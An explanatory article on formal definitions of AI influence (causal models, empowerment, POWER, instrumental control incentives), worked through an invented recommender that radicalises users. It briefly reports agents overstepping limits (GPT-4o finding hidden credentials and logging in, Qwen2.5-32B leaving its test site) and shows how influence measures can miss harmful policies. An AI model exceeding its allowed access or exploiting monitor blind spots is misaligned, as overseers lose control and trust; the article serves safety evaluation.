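# Formal Definitions of an Agent's Influence on a Variable in AI Alignment Research

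## What it means to say that an agent influences a variable

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of it concerns influence, such as whether a system would manipulate its users or interfere with an attempt to switch it off. To check for this before a system goes into use, researchers need a definition of influence exact enough to calculate with, and they have proposed several. Each starts from an agent, which is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, and a variable, which is anything that can take different values, such as a person's opinion. The definitions differ largely because the everyday word "influence" covers several questions, which a small example can distinguish.

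In this invented example, with made-up numbers, a recommender system picks what a social media user sees next. It shows the user one post, either neutral or provocative. 10% of users hold extreme opinions after the neutral post and 60% after the provocative one, and the rest hold moderate opinions. The recommender's objective is clicks, and the example has two versions that differ in what determines them. In version A, clicks depend only on the user's opinion, so a moderate user clicks 2 times and an extreme user 5 times after either post. In version B, clicks depend only on the post, with the neutral post drawing 2.3 clicks on average and the provocative post 3.8.

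The two versions produce the same average clicks and the same average shift in opinions. In version A the neutral post gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 clicks on average and the provocative post gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8, as in version B. The best policy is also the same. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its decision from what it observes. Here the recommender observes nothing about the user, so its best policy is to show the provocative post every time. A company that tried the two posts on random groups of users and compared average clicks and average opinions could not tell which version it was running. Yet in version A the recommender gets its extra 1.5 clicks by making people extreme, while in version B it would get them even if nobody changed their mind.

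The same ambiguity arises in research on real feeds. Earlier work reviewed in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) found that sensationalist, moralizing and toxic content gets more engagement, and a field experiment showed that the link is causal for toxic content. That finding fits both version A and version B. The evidence on opinions is less settled. In a study reviewed in the same paper, Gauthier and colleagues switched users between algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed results on political opinions and no change in affective polarization (hostility towards the other political side). However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized, engagement-driven ranking increased polarization compared with a neutral ranking. Even if a feed raises both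 clicks and polarization, it could work like either version.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether the recommender influences opinions may want to know whether it could change them, which depends on the options available to it. Showing one post would leave 10% of users with extreme opinions, while showing the other would leave 60%. The recommender could therefore change opinions, whichever post it actually shows.

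The person may instead want to know whether the recommender does change users' opinions, which depends on its policy. A recommender that always shows the neutral post has the same power over opinions but doesn't use it. One that always shows the provocative post leaves 60% of users extreme, but calling this a change requires a baseline, which is a state or policy to compare it with. The obvious baseline here is showing the neutral post.

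A designer worried about manipulation wants to know instead whether the recommender gains by changing opinions, and the two versions differ on this. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a case much like version B, where a recommender may shift preferences without intending to if the persuasive videos are ones that users would have clicked on before their preferences changed. An unintended shift may harm users just as much, but it may call for a different remedy.

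Finally, a user who saw the provocative post and now holds extreme views may ask whether the post caused those views. The user cannot tell from percentages, because some users would have become extreme after seeing the neutral post too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the traditional approach, which is to ask whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. Philosophers have found that no simple version of this test works for every actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion.

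### Structural causal models and interventions

To make these questions exact, most of the literature uses structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of equations giving each variable's value from its direct causes and independent random factors. In the formulation of Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, it has four parts: the variables inside the model, the background variables outside it, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background. For the recommender the equations could be:

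- Post = whatever the policy selects
- Opinion = extreme if E < 0.1 after the neutral post, or if E < 0.6 after the provocative one; otherwise moderate
- Clicks = 2 or 5 according to Opinion (version A), or 2.3 or 3.8 according to Post (version B)

E is a background variable that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. One can think of it as the user's resistance to extreme views. E is the only source of randomness in the user's opinion, so once E is known, the model determines what that opinion would be after either post.

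An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, cutting it off from its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the variable's equation with that value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it sets the flame directly. This changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because changes travel only from causes to effects. An intervention that sets the flame to low is usually written do(Flame = low).

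Intervening on a variable is different from observing it, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, where age is scaled from 0 to 1. Physicians give the first treatment to patients older than 0.8 and the second to everyone else. Patients recover on the first treatment if their age is below 0.4, and on the second if it is below, say, 0.2. The clinic's records show that nobody recovers on the first treatment and 25% recover on the second. Assigning the treatments by intervention instead would give recovery rates of 40% on the first and 20% on the second. The first treatment is better, but it looks useless in the records because only the oldest patients get it.

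Bareinboim and colleagues also treat adopting a policy as an intervention that replaces whatever previously determined an action with the agent's decision rule. This is how a structural causal model represents an agent. We can then determine whether the recommender could change opinions by comparing do(Post = neutral) with do(Post = provocative), and whether it does change them by comparing its actual policy with another policy.

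### Opinions as they would have been

Interventions on the post produce the same averages in versions A and B, but an intervention on opinion can distinguish them. If everyone sees the provocative post while every opinion is set to moderate, version A yields 2 clicks and version B still yields 3.8. However, this intervention does not quite isolate what the recommender does through opinions, because it also makes moderate the 10% of users who would have been extreme after the neutral post, and the recommender's choice of post did not affect their views.

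Pearl (2013, first published in 2001) draws the distinction in *Direct and Indirect Effects* with a medical case. A patient takes aspirin only when under treatment, and the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment helps if one fixes the aspirin at some dose, but does nothing if one holds it at the level the patient would have taken without treatment, which is none. Pearl calls the effect at a fixed dose controlled and the effect at the patient's untreated level natural, because the latter leaves the patient's own habits as they were.

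The natural comparison uses potential responses and nested counterfactuals. A potential response is the value a variable would take under a given intervention, for a given setting of the background variables. For a user with E = 0.3, the potential response of opinion is "moderate" under the neutral post and "extreme" under the provocative one. A nested counterfactual uses one potential response as the value set by another intervention. In the recommender example, it is the number of clicks the provocative post would get if each user's opinion were what it would have been after the neutral post. The user with E = 0.3 would then click 2 times instead of 5 in version A, and would still click 3.8 times on average in version B. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to a recommender that chooses between political and apolitical posts.

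| Quantity | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users extreme after the neutral / provocative post | 10% / 60% | 10% / 60% |
| Expected clicks after the neutral / provocative post | 2.3 / 3.8 | 2.3 / 3.8 |
| Expected clicks after the provocative post, all opinions set to moderate | 2 | 3.8 |
| Expected clicks after the provocative post, opinions as after the neutral post | 2.3 | 3.8 |

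Nobody can observe a nested counterfactual directly, because it combines events from two incompatible histories. An experimenter would have to show a user the neutral post, note the resulting opinion, and then show the same user the provocative post as though the first had never happened. Pearl proved that the average can still be computed from ordinary data if the background factors behind the different variables are independent. In the simplest case, one takes the clicks that moderate and extreme users each give after the neutral post, multiplies them by the change in each group's share that the provocative post causes, and adds the results. Version A gives 5 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 clicks gained through opinion. Version B gives 2.3 × 0.5 − 2.3 × 0.5 = 0. A researcher can therefore distinguish the versions with a log that records post, opinion and clicks together for each user, which was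 not possible with the separate averages.

The formula depends on the independence assumption, though. Suppose that in version B some hidden trait, perhaps loneliness, made people both easier to radicalize and quicker to click. Extreme users would then click more than moderate ones after the same post, and the formula would show a gain through opinion that does not exist. Carey notes that such quantities have drawn criticism because they rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. A practical obstacle is that platforms record clicks, not opinions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, work around this by training a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would shift under a recommender not yet deployed.

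The difficulty is greater for a single user. Under the equations above, 10% of users turn extreme after either post, 50% only after the provocative one, and 40% after neither. Five in six of those who are extreme after the provocative post would therefore have stayed moderate after the neutral one. Now suppose that a user's resistance to one post were independent of their resistance to the other. The neutral post would still leave 10% of users extreme and the provocative post 60%, but 54% would turn extreme only after the provocative post, so the share who would have stayed moderate after the neutral one rises to nine in ten. No trial of the two posts could distinguish these models, although the percentages do imply that the share is between five in six and all of them. Carey makes the same point with two models of a sprinkler and a lawn, which predict the same results for every intervention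 but imply different things about what would have happened to grass that is in fact healthy.

### Diagrams, states and horizons

Researchers often know which variables affect which without knowing the equations. In that case, they use a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that marks some nodes as an agent's decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, call the remaining nodes chance nodes. An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a direct cause, and an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The decision has no equation until someone supplies a policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses this framework to study how one might get an AI system to report what it knows.

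In version A, the diagram is a chain, Post → Opinion → Clicks. In version B, the post has separate arrows to opinion and clicks. The recommender diagram that Everitt and colleagues published is more general than either. It has arrows to clicks from both the posts and the influenced opinions, and it includes users' initial opinions. Each version is a special case of it in which one arrow carries no effect. A diagram of this kind can therefore rule out some kinds of influence, because there can be no effect without a path, but it cannot show that an effect is present or how strong it is.

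The recommender has acted only once so far, but the standard model for an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old one and the action. For a recommender with returning users, the state might be the user's opinion on arrival, and the reward might be the number of clicks in that visit. The horizon is how far ahead rewards count. It can be a fixed number of steps, or a discount factor can gradually reduce the weight of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a click on the tenth visit counts for about 0.39 of a click on the first. The horizon matters because changing a user's opinion may increase clicks only on later visits. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained to do well over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift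 users' preferences so that they become easier to satisfy.

### Mutual information

Some definitions measure influence in bits, using two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the value is certain. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). If the recommender picks its post by tossing a fair coin, 35% of users end up extreme, so the entropy of a user's opinion is 0.934 bits. Once the post is known, the remaining entropy is 0.469 bits if it was neutral and 0.971 bits if it was provocative, an average of 0.720 bits. The mutual information between the post and the opinion is therefore about 0.21 bits.

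This number depends on how often the agent takes each action, as well as on what the actions do. If the recommender showed the provocative post to one user in a hundred, the mutual information would drop to about 0.01 bits, although the post would affect each person who saw it just as much. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, use the example of a lottery, where winning changes a person's spending enormously, but so few people win that the mutual information between lottery results and spending is close to zero. They conclude that the measure describes the effect of the lottery as an institution, not the effect of winning it.

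Mutual information also doesn't show the direction of cause. Suppose posts had no effect on anyone, and the recommender showed provocative posts to users who were already extreme and neutral posts to the rest. If half the users were extreme, the mutual information between post and opinion would be one bit, the maximum for two binary variables, even though the recommender had influenced nobody. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) traces this problem to the measure's origins in the study of communication channels. In a channel, the input and output are dependent only because the input affects the output, so a causal reading is safe, but in a general causal network a common cause can produce the same dependence. Schamberg and colleagues describe a solution from Ay and Polani, which is to compute the quantity from the probabilities that hold when one sets the post by intervention.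 Ay and Polani call the result information flow, and it is zero for the recommender whose posts have no effect.

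## Empowerment and other measures of what an agent could change

A measure of what an agent could change needs no information about the agent's goals, because it depends only on the agent's options and their consequences. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the best-known such measure in *Empowerment*. They were looking for a general account of what organisms strive for, and noticed that sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. They treated an agent's actions as the input to a noisy communication channel, and what the agent later senses as the output. This measures options more precisely than counting the available actions, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

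Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions could carry into later states:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of action a. The mutual information I(A; S) depends on p(a), but its maximum over all choices of p(a) depends only on how the actions affect S.

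For the recommender's empowerment over a user's opinion, let p be the probability of showing the provocative post. A share 0.1 + 0.5p of users then end up extreme. Subtracting the entropy that remains once the post is known gives

I(Post; Opinion) = H(0.1 + 0.5p) − 0.469(1 − p) − 0.971p

where H(q) is the entropy of a variable with two values of probability q and 1 − q. This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and 0.214 bits when the recommender tosses a fair coin. It peaks at about 0.215 bits when p is about 0.465. The equation for opinion is the same in versions A and B, so the recommender's empowerment over opinion is 0.215 bits in both.

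With more than a few actions, finding the maximum requires an algorithm, usually the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe in *Empowerment*. It starts by giving every action the same probability. It then repeatedly calculates how much each action's distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution, and shifts probability towards the actions that differ most. For the recommender, the neutral post differs slightly more at first (0.242 bits against 0.186), so its probability rises until both posts score 0.215. If every action has one certain outcome, no algorithm is necessary, because the capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. For example, if one post always made a user's opinion moderate and the other always made it extreme, the capacity would be log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

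Bits are a poor guide to the importance of an effect, so an effect of 0.215 bits may still be important. For example, a referendum campaign might choose between two advertisements, one that leaves 44% of voters in favor and one that leaves 56%. Its empowerment over a single voter is only about 0.01 bits, yet its choice of advertisement decides the referendum. Only a value of zero is reassuring, because every action then leads to the same distribution of outcomes and no policy can make a difference.

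### Horizon, sensor and feedback

Calculating empowerment requires choosing how far ahead to look. Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the capacity from a sequence of n actions to what the agent senses at the end of it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) calculates three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The values range from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the taxi can bring about the equivalent of roughly 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. Empowerment is generally low in the corners and high in the center. Although nobody had told the program that collecting passengers was the task, empowerment also rises near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up is another way to change the situation.

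Measuring empowerment also requires choosing a sensor, the part of the world in which influence counts. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent itself can perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the effect, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. That restriction suits a theory of how organisms behave but is risky in a safety test. Suppose the recommender can sense only clicks. In version A, the clicks reveal the opinion exactly, so the recommender's empowerment is still 0.215 bits. In version B, taking the click equation literally, the clicks reveal the post exactly, so its empowerment is one bit. A test based on the recommender's own sensor would give the higher score to version B, where clicks have nothing to do with opinions. An auditor concerned about opinions has to measure the capacity over opinions,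 whether or not the recommender can observe them.

The third choice is whether the agent can react to events along the way. Open-loop empowerment assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, while closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what the agent has sensed so far. Suppose rain is as likely as sun, and the variable of interest is whether a person carries an umbrella exactly when it rains. Someone who packs the night before will be right half the time whatever they pack, so their empowerment over being right is zero. Someone who looks out of the window before packing can ensure that they are right or that they are wrong, so their empowerment is 1 bit.

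Closed-loop calculations use directed information, which adds up over the steps how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, given the states before it:

Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) maximizes this sum over all policies that can depend on the history. The result is never lower than open-loop empowerment, and with N actions it cannot exceed log₂ N bits per step. Most early work used the open-loop form because it is much easier to compute, and Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings. The closed-loop form is safer for an AI agent that observes its environment before each action, because the open-loop form can miss influence that depends on feedback.

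### Why capacity differs from mutual information

Calculating mutual information with every action equally likely may be easier than calculating capacity, but it can greatly understate what the agent could change. In an example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information between action and outcome is about 0.05 nats, as if the agent could change almost nothing. The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent can reach two distinct outcomes and could choose each half the time. The same problem would arise for a recommender with 99 interchangeable neutral posts and one provocative post. Picking posts at random would give a mutual information of 0.01 bits with the user's opinion, but the capacity would still be 0.215 bits.

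The gap between mutual information and capacity can widen with the horizon. Jung and colleagues also describe an environment with three states, one of which is a dead end. From one of the other states, the agent's two actions lead to different outcomes, so both measures are initially equivalent to two outcomes. Over five steps there are 32 possible action sequences, many of which lead to the dead end. If all sequences are equally likely, mutual information falls to the equivalent of 1.14 outcomes, while capacity stays at 2. Poorly chosen action probabilities would therefore understate the agent's influence when most action sequences have little effect and a few matter a great deal.

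### Realised influence

Another option is to measure realised influence, the information that an agent's actions carry into later states under the policy it actually follows. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, call this effective empowerment. They compute the mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, given the state in which the agent acted, and average it over the states the agent encounters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that realised influence can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over possible behaviors, including the agent's actual behavior.

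Realised influence looks like a measure of what the agent does change, but it behaves strangely when applied to the recommender:

| Policy | Users left extreme | Realised influence (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 10% | 0 | 0.215 |
| Provocative for 1 user in 100 | 10.5% | 0.01 | 0.215 |
| Fair coin | 35% | 0.214 | 0.215 |
| Always provocative | 60% | 0 | 0.215 |

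The recommender that always posts provocatively has zero realised influence, even though half its users become extreme and would have stayed moderate after the neutral post. Mutual information measures how outcomes vary with the agent's choices, and this agent always makes the same choice. In effect, the measure compares each action with the agent's average behavior, so an agent that always takes the same harmful action gets a score of zero.

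The problem affects any policy in which the current state determines the action, including one that picks a different post for each type of user. The best policies are often of this kind. The recommender's is, so successfully training it to maximize clicks would reduce realised influence to zero while producing as many extreme users as possible. An auditor who treated a low score as a sign of safety would approve the resulting policy.

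### Estimates for language models and groups of agents

Song and colleagues use realised influence for a different purpose, as a general test of ability that needs no list of tasks. They apply it to language-model agents, in which a language model acts through tools such as a web browser. Counting how often each action leads to each state does not work on text, because many sentences can describe the same state. Their method, EELMA, instead turns observations and actions into numerical vectors, then trains neural networks to identify which later observation belongs with a given earlier one, once with the action as an input and once without. The more the action helps, the greater its estimated influence. In two text games where the true value can be calculated, its rank correlation with the estimates was 0.80 to 0.94.

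These agents do not score zero, partly because the researchers gave them many different goals. An agent in the same state will then act differently depending on its goal, which supplies the variation that the constant recommender lacks. The estimates rose and fell with the agents' ability in several tests. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, realised influence fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, estimated influence correlated strongly with reward on three of the four kinds of site. It had no clear relationship with reward on the fourth, a shopping site, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

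Other failures came from influence unrelated to the task. In 40% of its attempts at tasks on a simulated copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit. It failed the tasks but still had a high score because it reached many different pages. In a customer-service benchmark, small models made so many kinds of invalid request that the variety of error messages counted as influence. The Reddit result is an error if the score is meant to measure competence, but a safety monitor should detect an agent leaving its test environment. Counting the error messages as influence is a mistake for either purpose.

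Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could flag an agent that gains more access than its designers intended. They hid a username and password on a website and left the agent to find them and log in, which GPT-4o did in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, a negative value they attribute to their approximation. This suggests the method can pick out important moments without a list of dangerous actions. However, the researchers acknowledge that it does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. The recommender has this kind of influence, and a log of web pages and clicks would not record it.

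When several agents act in the same environment, the influence of one depends on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the actions of all the other agents as noise in each agent's channel. The agents take turns adjusting the action probabilities used to calculate their capacities, until none can increase its own capacity by adjusting further. Approximating the environment as linear and the noise as Gaussian makes the calculation tractable. In the paper's simulations, each agent acted to increase its own empowerment. Two pendulums joined by a tendon cooperated if they were about equally strong, but otherwise one came to dominate the other. A flock of 125 agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions, whereas agents in the standard flocking model settle on a shared heading. Neither group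 was given a social goal, so agents that pursue only their own influence can end up competing for control.

Other researchers have adapted the measure to assist people, by training an AI to raise its user's empowerment. To compare energy efficiency, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose empowerment per joule, which is the capacity of an agent's channel divided by the agent's expected energy use. They warn that these figures are comparable only between systems tested with the same horizon, noise and energy accounting.

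### Control as a guarantee

Empowerment comes in degrees, whereas *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines control as all-or-nothing, without using probabilities. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each option open to the agent, a column for each way the environment could be, and a possible world in each cell. The agent can ensure a property if every world in at least one row has it, and can prevent the property if at least one row contains no world that has it. The agent controls a property if it can do both.

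Garrabrant's example is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If they have to choose before seeing the weather, they can control whether they carry one. If they see the weather first, they can also control whether their choice matches it. Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor hits the earth before the person is born. The person now controls nothing, because every row has a cell with no person and no umbrella.

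For the recommender, the columns are ranges of E, the user's resistance to extreme views:

| | E below 0.1 | E from 0.1 to 0.6 | E above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | Extreme | Moderate | Moderate |
| Provocative post | Extreme | Extreme | Moderate |

Each row contains both opinions, so the recommender can neither ensure nor prevent an extreme opinion and does not control it under this definition. Failing to meet such a strict definition is no evidence of safety. Because people's reactions are never certain, almost any recommender would pass a test that looks for opinions it can control, however many people it radicalized.

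One way to relax the standard is "assume", an operation mentioned in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that restricts the frame to certain environments. If we assume that a user's resistance lies between 0.1 and 0.6, the recommender controls that user's opinion. Half of all users are in that range, but this share depends on the model. If users' resistance to the two posts were independent, the recommender would control the opinions of 58% of users, made up of the 54% who turn extreme only after the provocative post and the 4% who do so only after the neutral one. Empowerment is 0.215 bits in either case because it depends only on the percentages that an experiment could measure.

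The other way is to require only a sufficient probability. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) moves in this direction by defining "manageability" as being able to ensure a property provided that other agents behave in particular ways with a given certainty. A similar threshold could be applied to the recommender. If it could make a user moderate with probability 0.9 or extreme with probability 0.6, it would control opinions at any threshold up to 0.6 but not above it. Whether it counts as having control would therefore depend on the threshold someone chooses.

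### POWER and the choice of goals

Neither empowerment nor controllability takes account of how useful the options are. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues define a measure called POWER that does, by averaging over many goals the agent might have. One draws a reward function R at random from a chosen distribution, finds the best total reward the agent could obtain from its present state, and averages the result over all draws:

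POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected discounted reward attainable from state s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average per step. Turner and colleagues used the measure to argue that optimal agents tend to seek power under a wide range of objectives.

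Suppose that a user keeps the opinion they form, and that the recommender's rewards for a moderate and an extreme user are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Half the time, the moderate user brings the higher reward and the neutral post is the best choice; otherwise, the provocative post is. The higher reward averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3, so the recommender's expected reward is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633 in the first case and 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.533 in the second. Its POWER is the average of these, 0.583. If only the neutral post were available, POWER would be 0.5, so the provocative post adds 0.083.

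A serious objection is that POWER depends heavily on the chosen distribution of rewards, even when the recommender's options and their effects stay the same. If all the rewards drawn favor moderate users, POWER is 0.633 with or without the provocative post, so the ability to radicalize people appears to be worth nothing. If they all favor extreme users, the same post raises POWER from 0.367 to 0.533, twice the gain under the even distribution.

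Training selects for particular goals, so the goals of trained systems need not resemble random draws from an even distribution. A defender could reply that POWER is meant for cases where nobody knows the agent's goal, and that an even distribution reasonably represents that ignorance. POWER is still more convincing as an account of why many different goals would favor the same options than as a prediction about a particular system.

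Empowerment ignores rewards, so defining it doesn't require choosing a distribution over them, but drawing conclusions about an agent's ability does. For example, Song and colleagues cite a result of Myers and colleagues that realised influence sets a lower bound on an agent's average reward. The proof assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed across states.

### Use, value and motive

None of these capacity measures accounts for how an agent uses its capacity. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns how an agent could affect the world, not what it goes on to do. A recommender that never shows the provocative post has the same capacity as one that always shows it. Realised influence was an attempt to measure use, but it is zero for both recommenders.

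These measures also leave out whether the influence is good or bad for anyone. If a recommender could choose between two default settings that left 10% or 60% of users with a dark background on their screens, its empowerment over backgrounds would be 0.215 bits, the same as for extremism. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an interface that gives a person vast influence over things irrelevant to any goal they might have can have higher empowerment than one that lets them reach every such goal. POWER does assign values to outcomes, but they are the values of hypothetical agents, not of the people affected.

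These measures also leave out the agent's motive. The recommender gains from making users extreme only in version A, but in both versions its empowerment over opinion is 0.215 bits, it fails to control opinion, and its POWER is 0.583. The results are the same because the versions differ only in their equation for clicks, which none of these calculations uses.

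## Instrumental control incentives

A definition can determine whether the recommender gains by changing opinions only if it takes account of the recommender's utility, which here is the number of clicks. Decision analysts have long used a concept that does this, called value of control. It is the amount by which an agent's best expected utility would rise if the agent could also set some variable however it liked. In Carey's example, a player scores 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden coin has landed and 0 otherwise, so the player's expected score is 0.5. A player who could choose how the coin lands would always score 1, so the value of control over the coin is 0.5.

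In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, a variable X has positive value of control if

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g]

Here π is the agent's policy, U is its utility, and g is a new equation for X that may use the same inputs as the old one. U_g is the utility once g has replaced the old equation. In version A of the recommender example, the best new equation for opinion makes every user extreme. That would raise expected clicks from 3.8 to 5, so the value of control over opinion is 1.2 clicks. In version B the value is zero, because clicks do not depend on opinion.

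Value of control therefore distinguishes the two versions, but it ignores what the agent can do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a chess program. The program would win at once if its opponent resigned, so the opponent's resignation has positive value of control, even if no move could cause it. The same problem arises in version A if we treat a user's resistance to extreme views as a variable in the model. Setting everyone's resistance below 0.1 would make everyone extreme and gain 1.2 clicks, but neither post affects resistance.

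Value of control can also err in the other direction, by being zero when an agent already benefits from influencing a variable. Suppose the provocative post made every user extreme. The version A recommender would then get 5 clicks from each user, and unlimited control over opinions could not add more. The value of control over opinion would be zero, although all the recommender's extra clicks would come from changing opinions. Value of control measures what an agent would gain from more control than it has, so it is more useful for predicting what an agent would do with new abilities than for describing what it does with its present ones.

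### The definition

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decision affects its utility through that variable under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues express this with a nested counterfactual. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a decision context c if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E_π*[U | c]

The decision context c is what the agent has observed before it decides. The right-hand side is the expected utility when the agent follows π*. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the agent still follows π* but X takes the value it would have had after some other decision d.

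In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formula by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if changing the first copy changes its utility. The decision must therefore affect X, and X must affect utility, which excludes the example of the resigning chess opponent.

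For the recommender, π* always shows the provocative post and d is the neutral post. The left-hand side is the nested counterfactual calculated earlier, which was 2.3 clicks in version A and 3.8 in version B. The right-hand side is 3.8 in both, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion in version A but not in version B. The table compares these results with value of control, including the two cases where value of control was misleading.

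| Case | Variable | Value of control (clicks) | Clicks gained through the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Opinion | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Version A | Resistance | 1.2 | 0 |
| Version A, if the provocative post made everyone extreme | Opinion | 0 | 2.7 |
| Version B | Opinion | 0 | 0 |

The two recommenders behave identically, but the incentive helps predict what each would do if its options changed. Suppose a new post became available that made 80% of users extreme. In version A, it would earn 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 clicks, so the best policy would be to switch to it. In version B, the recommender's choice would not depend on the new post's effect on opinions.

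However, an agent can still influence a variable harmfully without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Version B radicalizes half its users as a side effect, and it would pass a test for instrumental control incentives alone.

### Every policy, some context, some alternative

The formula does not specify whether the inequality must hold for every alternative decision d or for at least one, but only the second reading works. If the inequality had to hold for every d, no agent would ever have an incentive, because the two sides are equal when d is the action the policy takes anyway and X keeps its actual value. Carey and colleagues' 2020 version, called "control incentive", explicitly requires that for every optimal policy there is some context and some alternative decision for which the two sides differ.

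The definition requires only one context in which the incentive exists, but that context must have positive probability, so a situation that never arises cannot create an incentive. Suppose the recommender could see which users had opinions that no post would change. It would have no incentive on those users' opinions, but in version A it would still have one on everyone else's, and the definition would count this as an incentive on opinion.

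The inequality must hold under every optimal policy, so a single optimal policy that fails it is enough to rule out an incentive. Suppose the version A recommender could also show a cat video that gets 3.8 clicks whatever the user's opinion. Always showing the cat video and always showing the provocative post would then both be optimal. Under the first policy, opinions make no difference to clicks, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Yet training could just as easily produce the second policy, which gets its extra clicks by making people extreme. If the cat video got 3.7 clicks instead, only the second policy would be optimal and the incentive would return. A cautious auditor should therefore check whether *any* optimal policy gains clicks by changing opinions.

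The definition also applies only to optimal policies, so it cannot show whether a poorly trained recommender will learn that the provocative post gets more clicks.

The inequality holds whether the difference is positive or negative, so an "incentive" in this sense need not be a gain. Suppose everyone clicked 2.3 times after the neutral post, while after the provocative post moderate users clicked 5 times and extreme users 3 times. The provocative post would still be best, with an average of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 clicks. If opinions stayed as they would have been after the neutral post, it would get 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. The recommender therefore loses one click on average by making people more extreme, but it still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Anyone using the definition to look for manipulation therefore needs to report the sign of the difference as well.

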